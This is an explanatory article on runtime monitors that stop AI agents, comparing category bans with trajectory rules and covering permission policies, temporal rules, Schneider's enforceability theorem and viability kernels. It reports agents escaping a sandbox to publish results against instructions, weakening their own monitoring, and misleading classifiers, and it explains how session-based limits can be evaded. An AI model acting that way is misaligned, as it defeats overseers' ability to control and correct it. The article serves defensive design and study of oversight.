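# When a runtime monitor should stop an AI agent: banning kinds of action or intervening on dangerous trajectories

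## What a runtime monitor watches and when it can act

A runtime monitor is a program that observes an AI agent while it runs and decides, before or after each action, whether to intervene. The agents are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. Training shapes how an agent tends to behave, and tests before release sample that behaviour under conditions chosen in advance. A monitor works later, on the live run. It can block an action, replace it with a safer one, pause the agent for human review, or end the run.

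A runtime monitor's designer has to decide when it should act. A category rule forbids whole kinds of action, such as deleting files or sending payments, whatever the circumstances. Under a trajectory rule, whether an action is allowed depends on the current state, on what has happened so far or on what the monitor predicts will happen next. The agent may delete files and send payments until its path leads toward harm that could soon become unavoidable. Category rules are easy to check and explain, but they block a lot of harmless work and can miss harm that results from a series of permitted steps. Trajectory rules can avoid both problems if the monitor models the agent's surroundings and predicts the course of the run well enough.

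The choice between banning kinds of action and intervening on dangerous trajectories mattered less when a person approved every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions. The most trusting users let its coding agent work alone for more than forty minutes. Experienced users moved toward automatic approval, though they also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes how to build agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learn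 then Bet* that agents now run for hundreds of steps with little or no supervision. The usual safeguards are crude, such as a limit on the number of steps or a keyword filter.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with a model built for long runs. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions of the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and then published the results in a public code repository. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that reads the whole run, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an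 outcome nobody would approve.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most language-model agents follow the same pattern. A program called the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies in text. If the reply is an answer, the loop ends. If it is a tool call, such as a request to run a command, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

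The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again, which now pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call. The task takes four passes through the loop and five tool calls. Larger requests chain dozens of calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it returns control to the user.

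The model can only output a request for an action, which the harness then performs. Another program can intervene between the request and its execution.

The loop also gives a reason to keep safety limits outside the agent. The conversation serves as the agent's working memory, and its length is limited. When it grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. OpenAI likewise found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The agent may therefore lose a spending limit stated only in the user's opening request halfway through the job, but a monitor that stores the limit separately will still have it.

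### Before an action, after it, or over the whole run

A monitor has the most power when it checks an action before it happens. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach hooks, small programs that the harness calls at fixed points in the loop. According to Anthropic's guide, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can allow the call, refuse it, rewrite the arguments or refer the decision to a person. If several hooks disagree, a refusal overrides the other decisions. *MENTOR* (2026) also puts a monitor before the tool call, and each refusal includes advice on which other call has to come first or which arguments would have been acceptable. The drawback is that the monitor must judge a call without knowing its result.

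A monitor that runs after an action can check the result, but the tool has already run. A hook at this point can affect only what the agent does next, by adding a note to the tool's output or replacing the output before the model reads it. Anthropic's spending cap also acts late, because the harness can calculate the price of a model response only when the response arrives. Total spending can therefore exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever any helper agents still running spend before they stop. Anthropic advises users to leave a margin for this.

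A hook can run alongside the agent without making it wait. This suits logging, but the hook cannot block anything because the agent has moved on. A designer also needs to know what the harness does when a hook fails to return a verdict. By default, if a hook crashes before a tool call, the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks, but if the hook runs out of time, the harness blocks the call.

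A monitor can also assess the run as a whole. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) combines two layers. One executes or blocks each action before it reaches the environment. The other checks the run after each step for patterns that no single call would reveal, such as repeating an invalid command, circling between equivalent states or using up the budget without progress. *AgentTether* (2026) scores the agent's steps and keeps a running average that gives recent steps the most weight, so that one exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an older OpenAI system that reviews sessions only after they end and sends suspicious ones to people,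 so it can help improve later runs but cannot stop the run under review.

Monitors also differ in what they read. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they read the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the results, but not the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's after-the-fact system reads the reasoning too. The 2026 paper also sorts rules by how much of the record they need. Some need only the current call, which makes them category rules. Others are trajectory rules because they need information about earlier events, such as where the agent got a payee's name or how long ago an enabling step took place. The paper's formal checks can't handle rules about the meaning of free text.

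### States, margins and errors

Much of the vocabulary for comparing rules comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to control systems such as aircraft and power plants. The *state* is the set of facts about the agent and its surroundings that determine what can happen next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Action a₁ leads from state s₀ to s₁, a₂ leads from s₁ to s₂, and so on.

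The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as harm and that the system must never enter, and the *permitted set* contains all other states. People have to decide which states are unsafe. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, leave this to experts in the field where the agent works. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, insist on defining failure by outcomes in the world. For example, they count a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living as a failure, even if the text that led to it seemed harmless.

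A *margin* is a number that measures how far a state is from the boundary of the permitted set, positive inside and negative outside. For a shopping agent with a budget, Pandya and colleagues use the budget minus the total in the cart, and for a simulated car they use the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A margin describes only the present, so a car ten metres from a wall has the same margin whether it is parked or moving fast. The monitor may have only an estimate of the present state, because agents of this kind receive a partial description of their surroundings, such as the text of a web page, and have to infer the rest.

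Monitors make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an intervention on a run that would have stayed safe without it. A *miss* is a harmful action or run that the monitor lets through. Anthropic gives an example of a false alarm in the test-fixing case, where a cap of two passes would have stopped the run before the agent edited anything. False alarms are hard to count because once a monitor has stopped a run, nobody sees how it would have ended. Chen and colleagues therefore label complete runs that had no intervention. A run gets a 1 if, in hindsight, it needed intervention to reach an acceptable outcome, and a 0 if the agent could have carried on alone. Their experiment concerns failed coding tasks rather than harm, but harmful runs can be labeled the same way. The monitor's task is harder than labeling because it must decide from only the part of the run it has seen so far.

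### A stove left on and a refusal to steer

Wang and colleagues describe a household robot whose user asks it to prepare dinner while the user answers the phone. The robot puts water on to boil, then gets a new request to fetch a package from the front porch and leaves the kitchen. The safety requirement is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

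No single step here is unsafe. Cooking requires a lit stove, and fetching a package is harmless, so a ban on either would make the robot useless for the job. A rule against leaving the kitchen while the stove is on already depends on the state, and even that rule would stop the robot from stepping out for a minute. The danger grows the longer the robot is away. A monitor has to track whether the stove is on, where the robot is and how long ago it left. It has to act before the ten minutes are up, while the robot can still walk back, switch the stove off remotely or call for help. This is a *slow approach*, in which the robot moves toward the unsafe set in steps that each look harmless.

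Pandya and colleagues consider a language-model agent steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed, a case where doing nothing causes harm. Most existing monitors for language models flag a dangerous output and refuse it. This works tolerably for a chatbot, because withholding an answer usually leaves the world as it was. In their simulation, however, the car travels at a constant ten metres per second and the agent controls only the steering, so blocking the agent's commands does not turn the car away. One scene description puts the nearest obstacle 26 metres away, less than three seconds of travel. The monitor therefore needs a *fallback policy*, the behaviour that takes over when it intervenes, and it must intervene early enough for that behaviour to work.

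Both cases favour trajectory rules, but some actions do irreversible damage in one step, and a ban on them requires no forecast. Trajectory rules are also harder to design, because the designer has to find the last states from which harm is still avoidable, the edge of what control theorists call the viability kernel. If nobody can specify how the agent and its surroundings behave, the monitor has to estimate the risk from past runs, as Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard does.

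### An account that must not fall below $2,000

Both difficulties appear in an example simple enough to work through by hand. An agent manages a user's subscriptions and pays for them from an account whose balance must not fall below $2,000. The state consists of the balance *b* and the daily outflow *r*, the total that the current subscriptions take from the account each day. No money comes in, and nothing is random.

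Every day follows the same order:

1. The balance falls by the outflow, so that *b* becomes *b* − *r*.
2. The agent sets the outflow for the next day. It can raise *r* by $100, keep it as it is, or cut it by at most $100, and *r* never goes below zero.

Neither the agent nor the monitor can refuse charges to which the agent has already committed. If the monitor blocks a new subscription, the old ones continue to charge, and cancelling them lowers the outflow by no more than $100 a day.

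The unsafe set contains every state in which *b* is below $2,000, so a balance of exactly $2,000 is permitted. The margin is *b* − 2,000, which does not include the outflow, although the outflow determines how fast the margin shrinks. Each day, after the agent chooses a change and before it is carried out, the monitor reads *b*, *r* and the proposed change. It can allow the change or substitute another that is open to the agent.

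A category rule for this account might forbid the agent from ever raising the outflow, no matter how much money the account holds. A trajectory rule could allow a $100 increase on one day and forbid it on another, but the monitor would need both *r* and *b* to apply it.

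## Forbidding kinds of action outright

The ban on raising the outflow specifies what the agent may not do. For agents with many tools, developers often instead list what the agent may do and block everything else.

### Tool lists and permission policies

The coarsest list contains only the names of tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text. These run without further checks. When an agent requests the available tools on AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents, any that the current rules would always refuse are left out and are not shown to the model.

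Two calls to the same tool can have very different effects, so a list of tool names can permit far more than its author meant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

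Permission policies examine the contents of each call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes AgentCore's version, in which a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Each rule permits or forbids an action, specifies who is requesting it and on which resource, and can set conditions on the arguments. The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides all the "permit" rules.

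AWS gives two rules for a customer-service agent. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If the agent tries to refund $300 on an order from 120 days ago, both rules apply.

1. The model outputs a call to the refund tool, with the amount and the order date as arguments, and the call goes to the gateway.
2. The gateway compares the call with the first rule. The amount is below $500, so the permission applies.
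3. It compares the call with the second rule. The order is more than 90 days old, so the prohibition applies too.
4. The prohibition wins. The gateway refuses the call, and the refund tool never runs.

The same refund on a 30-day-old order would go through. A $700 refund on that order would fail because no rule permits it. Neither the sequence of the rules nor the agent's earlier actions affect the outcome.

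A rule can fail if the model supplies the facts it checks. In AWS's refund example, the order date comes from the model's own call, so a wrong date could allow a refund on an order that is too old. In another AWS example, the rule depends on the customer's tier, which comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter.

Cedar has no loops or memory, so analysis software can translate a set of rules into formulas and prove facts about it. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, though it would not have qualified under the old rule. The software reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.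 *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this ability to compare policies as a reason for adopting Cedar in NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. AWS has since launched Greenlight, which also uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

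A permission policy can only allow or refuse an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers more responses. Each rule in its language has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. In the paper's first example, when the agent tries to transfer money, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Another rule applies when a household robot is about to pour something. The monitor stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, which includes houseplants but not laptops. A rule can also substitute a fixed action or make the model re-examine its plan. Some conditions depend on the state, such as the distance to the car ahead, so the language can also express simple trajectory rules.

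The researchers tested the robot rules on ten categories of hazardous household task. Without the rules, the agent carried out 78.57% of the instructions that would break or drop something and 68.75% of those that would damage property. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the result shows how well such rules stop foreseen hazards but gives little idea of how well they would stop new ones.

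### Asking a person

A designer can also require human approval for a kind of action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably routine.

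Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had let through. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

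The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and may have cared less than an engineer would about a live database. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals catch dangerous commands in their own work. The decline over a session is stronger evidence that repeated prompts wear down attention, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

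Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic published both results while announcing that the classifier would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

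Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Designers who want human approval to be a meaningful check should therefore ask for it rarely and only for significant decisions. AgentSpec's transfer rule does this by allowing payments to family members without asking. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

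### Auto mode and its hard denies

The classifier in the experiment is part of auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Auto mode first applies the user's own permission rules, except for allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without further review. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model that compares the action with a list of block rules, looks for an exception and checks whether the user authorised the action.

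In an example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete the ones that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The user could have authorised the deletion with a clearer request.

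A *hard deny* blocks an action however clearly the user asks for it. The standard case is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

A Cedar rule compares values in a request, whereas a hard deny relies on the classifier to recognise that an action belongs to the forbidden kind. Uploading code may be routine or may leak it, depending on where it goes, so Anthropic has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The ban has no exceptions, but the classifier makes mistakes about which actions are banned.

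### The case for absolute bans

A monitor can enforce a ban on a kind of action without predicting the action's consequences. To enforce a ban on payments, it only has to recognise a payment, whereas predicting whether a payment will eventually empty an account requires knowing the balance, the other commitments and something about what the agent will do next. This is a large advantage when nobody can describe the agent's surroundings well enough to make such predictions.

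Banning a kind of action has the greatest advantage when a single action completes the harm. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Had the report been published, strangers could have copied it within minutes, and no later intervention would have recalled the copies. Mass deletion of data is similar if there is no backup. A monitor that waits for a worrying pattern to develop would act too late in these cases, because the first harmful action does all the damage.

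Fixed rules are also easier to audit. A compliance officer can read the refund policy, and the gateway returns the same decision for the same request every time. AWS lets administrators run a policy in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them, so they can see what it would have blocked. A risk prediction is harder to check because the auditor has to assess the model behind it as well as the threshold.

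An agent may also influence a risk estimate. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the auto mode classifier because an agent could use them to argue persuasively that a dangerous command is safe. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on a test set of real overeager actions. Persuasion has no effect on a Cedar rule, but the agent can still give it false inputs, as with the order date, so the strongest bans depend on facts that the agent does not control.

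In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This is a reason to forbid some actions regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. Auto mode's default rules block the agent from changing its own permission settings or disabling logs. Every other rule depends on these, because an agent that can switch off the monitor can escape the others.

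### Harmless actions blocked and harmful sequences allowed

The drawback of a ban is the harmless work it prevents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, with instructions from 25 categories of risk. The rules flagged 333 programs. After examining what each program would do, the researchers judged 58 of them harmless, including all 24 in a category called unsafe deserialization. Deserialization means rebuilding a data object from stored bytes, and it is dangerous if an attacker has supplied the bytes. The rule flagged these programs because they deserialized data, even though the bytes were fixed in advance and did no damage.

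The subscription account has the same problem, because a ban on raising the daily outflow also forbids subscriptions that pose no threat. For example, if the account holds $50,000 and the daily outflow is zero, the agent could safely start a subscription at $100 a day and cancel it the next day.

Narrower bans let more harmless work through, and they also let through harm that no single action reveals. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives three examples in which every call would pass a check of the current request:

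- An agent looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to that account.
- An agent stuck in a loop makes dozens of trades, although its total exposure has already passed the risk limit.
- An agent approves an insurance claim and denies the same claim seconds later.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes how someone could deliberately break a rule's purpose through a series of permitted actions. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be structuring, the crime of splitting a large sum into parts small enough to avoid a bank's reporting threshold. A rule applied to each request separately allows all five, which total $24,000. Lowering the limit per transfer would only lead the agent to make more of them, and banning transfers would block the useful ones too. The paper offers this as an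 illustration and leaves measurement of its framework to later work, but the gap follows from how such rules operate, because a monitor with no record of the first four transfers cannot treat the fifth differently.

### Bans that begin after an event

Some harmful sequences have a recognisable first step. For example, an agent cannot leak private data until it has read some, but after that any message it sends to outsiders might leak it. A designer can therefore allow both reading and sending at the start, then forbid messages to outsiders once the agent has read something private.

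Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) models a rule against sending messages after reading a file as a machine with two states. The machine starts in "no file read", where the program may send messages. When the program first reads a file, the machine moves to "file read" and stays there. The program may still read files in this state, but the monitor terminates it if it tries to send a message.

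This is already a trajectory rule, because whether the monitor allows a message depends on what the agent did earlier. It is an unusually simple one, since the monitor only has to store one fact and doesn't have to predict anything. It therefore keeps much of the appeal of category rules, and it doesn't restrict an agent that never touches private data.

AgentCore now supports such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains patterns that address all three harms above. One rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, so a transfer to an invented account number fails. Another adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and refuses any that would bring the total to 3,000, so if each transfer is for 1,000, the third is refused.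 A pair of rules lets whichever of two actions comes first block the other for two minutes, which would stop an agent from approving a claim and then promptly denying it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that rules with temporal conditions lose the formal analysis that Cedar provides, which is why AWS built a separate language for them. The engine must also store events, and checks can take longer as the log grows. The history covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset a count by starting a new session. AWS warns against relying on these limits to stop a determined caller. Even within a single session, no condition can cover more than the past 24 hours, so an agent that made one $4,800 transfer every two days would evade a limit on the running total.

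Timing causes a subtler problem, because agents often issue several calls at once. AgentCore records a tool's response shortly after the call completes, so the agent may briefly have the private data before the log shows a completed read. A ban on messages should therefore begin when the agent requests the data. In Dogwood, this takes a one-word change, matching a "request" instead of a "response".

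Another weakness, Schneider points out, is that a rule against sending covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified, and a program may have many, some well hidden. Language-model agents make this worse because they can write new programs. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what a script would do rather than the command that starts it, which reduces the problem but again relies on a model's judgment.

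### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider's main result describes the limits of this whole family of rules. His monitor observes each step of a running program and terminates the program if the next step would violate the policy. It has no information about what the program might do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions. Here *P*(σ) means that a run σ is acceptable.

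1. **The policy judges each run separately.** A program satisfies the policy exactly when *P*(σ) is true for each of its possible runs σ.
2. **No continuation redeems a bad beginning.** If *P*(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot let τ pass in the hope of a better ending.
3. **Every violation shows after finitely many steps.** If *P*(σ) is false, there is a number *i* such that *P* is already false for the first *i* steps of σ.

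Policies that meet all three conditions are called *safety properties*. Informally, they require that some definite bad thing never happens. A ban on an action qualifies, because the bad thing is the attempt to perform it. Bans that begin after an event qualify too, and Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access rules in this class.

Safety properties are easy to combine. If several monitors of this kind watch one program, they enforce all their policies at once, and adding another ban can never cause a violation of the existing ones. But another ban can make the program useless. Schneider notes the extreme case of a policy that is safe because it rules out every run.

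Other reasonable demands lie outside the class. Suppose a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serve that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether. A run that ends right after the payment is unacceptable, but it becomes acceptable if the seller goes on to provide the service, so the second condition fails.

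Secrecy fails the first condition because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A halting monitor can only enforce something stricter, such as the ban on messages after a file read. That ban prevents the leak, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. A monitor of this kind can't enforce secrecy without blocking some harmless actions, however carefully the designer writes the rule.

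The theorem shows that every policy a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but there are safety properties that such a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because the violation happens at a definite point, but terminating the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing.

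The subscription account has a clock of this kind. The requirement that the balance never fall below $2,000 is a safety property. Suppose the balance is $3,000, the daily outflow is $300, and the monitor halts the agent at once. The subscriptions keep charging, and after four days the balance is $1,800. A ban on raising the outflow would not prevent this either, because an agent can obey the ban by leaving the subscriptions alone.

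If the monitor could instead cut the outflow by $100 a day on the agent's behalf, the balance would stop falling at $2,400. Schneider's theorem does not cover a monitor that uses knowledge of what will happen next, and he left open how much power such knowledge adds. The monitor needs that knowledge here because the cuts work only if they begin while the account still has enough money to cover the upcoming charges.

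## Finding the last point from which harm can be avoided

If the account holds $3,000 and loses $300 a day, reducing the daily outflow by a further $100 each day is enough to keep the balance above $2,000. At $2,500, the same cuts come too late, even though the balance is still well above the floor. To let the agent act freely for as long as possible, a designer has to find the line between these two balances and make the monitor act before the balance crosses it. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, studies such lines.

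### Unsafe, doomed and recoverable states

The central concept in Aubin's *Viability Theory* (2011) is the *viability kernel*, the set of permitted states from which some course of action keeps the system in permitted states for ever. Marín and Chaudhary, who apply the theory to AI agents, give the definition in symbols. If *K* is the permitted set and *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, then

Viab(*K*) = { *x*₀ ∈ *K* : some trajectory from *x*₀ has *x*(*t*) ∈ *K* for all *t* ≥ 0 }

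The kernel divides all states into three regions:

- **Unsafe states** lie outside the permitted set. The harm has already happened.
- **Doomed states** are permitted, but every course of action from them ends in an unsafe state.
- **Recoverable states** make up the kernel. At least one course of action from them stays safe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the doomed region with a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The paper also calculates the kernel for a vehicle that can accelerate or brake by at most one unit. If the vehicle approaches the wall at speed *v* from a distance *d*, it can stop in time exactly when 2*d* ≥ *v*², so doubling its speed quadruples the distance it needs.

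A state is viable if *some* course of action from it stays safe, while a set of states is invariant if *every* course of action open to the system stays inside it. In the subscription account, most states with a comfortable balance are viable, because the agent could cancel everything in time. But no set of permitted states is invariant while the agent chooses freely, because it could keep raising the outflow until any balance was gone. A monitor can block the actions that lead out of the kernel, which makes the kernel invariant for the actions that remain.

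### Nagumo's condition

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that, for systems that move continuously, checking a set's boundary is enough to tell whether the set is invariant. It is invariant exactly when the motion at every point on the boundary is either inward or along it.

Suppose the set consists of the states where a margin *h*(*x*) is at least zero, and the system moves at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*(*x*)), where *u*(*x*) is the action chosen in state *x*. Given some smoothness conditions, Nagumo's test is then

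∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*(*x*)) ≥ 0 at every *x* where *h*(*x*) = 0

The gradient ∇*h* points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest, so the product on the left is the rate at which the margin changes as the system moves. The margin must not be falling at the boundary, where it is zero. For viability, it is enough that at least one available action meets this condition at each boundary point.

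In the car example, the kernel has the margin *h* = 2*d* − *v*². The distance *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the acceleration, which lies between −1 and 1. The margin therefore changes at the rate −2*v* − 2*va*, or −2*v*(1 + *a*). While the car is moving toward the wall, this rate is negative unless *a* = −1, so at the boundary only full braking keeps the car in the kernel. The plain permitted set, *d* ≥ 0, fails the test because when a car reaches the wall at speed *v*, the distance is still shrinking at that rate, and braking can't stop the car instantly.

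Language-model agents act in separate steps, and a single step can take an agent from some distance inside the kernel to outside it. A test applied only at the boundary would miss this, so the monitor has to calculate the next state from wherever the agent is and check whether that state is still in the kernel.

The *regulation map* assigns to each state *x* the set *R*(*x*) of actions that pass this check, meaning that they keep the system in the kernel. *R*(*x*) may contain every action deep inside the kernel, but it shrinks near the boundary and is empty in a doomed state. Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate monitor uses a map that always includes stopping the agent, but that option helps only where stopping is safe.

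### Deleting doomed states

If a system has finitely many states and actions, a short algorithm finds the kernel:

1. Start with all the permitted states.
2. Delete every state from which each available action leads to an unsafe or deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing. The states that remain are the kernel.

The result is correct because every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the system can continue safely forever. A deleted state has no such action. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) explains that the list after *k* rounds contains the states from which the system can stay within permitted states for *k* steps, and that once the list stops changing, it is the kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses a version that deletes pairs of states and actions, and the pairs left at the end are the regulation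 map.

Suppose that in the subscription account the balance lies between $2,000 and $10,000, the outflow never exceeds $1,000, and both are multiples of $100. That gives 891 permitted states. The algorithm's first round deletes the 55 states in which the next charge alone would take the balance below the floor, such as a balance of $2,000 with an outflow of $100. The second round's deletions include $2,200 with an outflow of $200, because the next charge would leave $2,000 and the outflow could not fall below $100. The third round deletes $2,500 with $300, the fourth $2,900 with $400, and the fifth $3,400 with $500. The tenth deletes a single state, $7,400 with $1,000, and the eleventh deletes nothing. The algorithm has then deleted 220 states, all of which a monitor that checked only the balance would have accepted, and 671 remain.

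The account has only two state variables. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, so with 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. The algorithm has to try every action in each state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) puts the practical limit of such methods at about six continuous variables. In a more realistic model of the account, recording whether each of 20 subscriptions was active would alone create more than a million combinations.

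Continuous quantities add a further difficulty because a computer has to replace them with a grid of points. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that the exact algorithm would have to handle sets of any shape, which no program can do. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that the standard grid method approaches the kernel from outside, so its answer generally includes some states that are actually doomed. A finer grid reduces their share but takes longer to compute. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) presents a method that errs on the side of caution at any resolution. This suits a monitor better because the error leads to a needless intervention rather than a missed disaster.

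A monitor can also check states one at a time, without computing the whole kernel. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that simulate a fixed fallback, such as braking hard, from the current state. If the simulated run stays within permitted states and ends in one known to be safe, such as a parked car, the current state is recoverable. This takes much less computation, but it identifies only the states from which that fallback works, and the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs.

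### The kernel of the subscription account

The account is simple enough to have an exact formula. Take *b* and *r* at the start of a day, before that day's charge. The agent cannot avoid the first charge, *r*. With maximum cuts, the following charges are *r* − 100, *r* − 200 and so on down to zero. Since *r* is a multiple of 100, these add up to

*r* + (*r* − 100) + … + 100 = *r*(*r* + 100)/200

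No course of action costs less. The kernel therefore consists of exactly those states in which

*b* − *r*(*r* + 100)/200 ≥ 2,000

With an outflow of $500, the unavoidable charges come to $1,500, so the balance must be at least $3,500 to stay at or above the $2,000 minimum. If the balance is $3,400, the agent can't prevent a shortfall even if it starts cutting at once. The balance falls to $2,900, $2,500, $2,200 and $2,000 over the first four days, and drops below the minimum only on the fifth, when it reaches $1,900.

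The distance from the kernel's boundary gives a better margin than *b* − 2,000:

*h* = *b* − *r*(*r* + 100)/200 − 2,000

This is the amount that would be left above the floor if the agent began cancelling immediately. The table shows the next morning's *h* for each of the agent's three choices, starting from an outflow of $500.

| Balance at start of day | Cut to $400 | Keep at $500 | Raise to $600 |
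|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $3,400 | −100 | −600 | −1,200 |
| $4,200 | 700 | 200 | −400 |
| $6,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

When the account holds $4,200, the monitor must block a new subscription. The day's charge would reduce the balance to $3,700, and raising the outflow to $600 would lead to at least $2,100 in further charges, leaving $1,600. Keeping the outflow at $500 is still safe because it leaves $2,200 after all the unavoidable charges. If the account holds $6,000, the monitor can allow the same subscription because it would leave $3,400.

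The algebra behind the table gives a rule that the monitor can apply without searching through future states. A maximum cut leaves *h* unchanged, keeping the outflow reduces *h* by *r*, and raising it reduces *h* by 2*r* + 100. The monitor can therefore always allow a maximum cut from a recoverable state. It can allow the agent to keep the outflow if *h* is at least *r*, and to raise it if *h* is at least 2*r* + 100.

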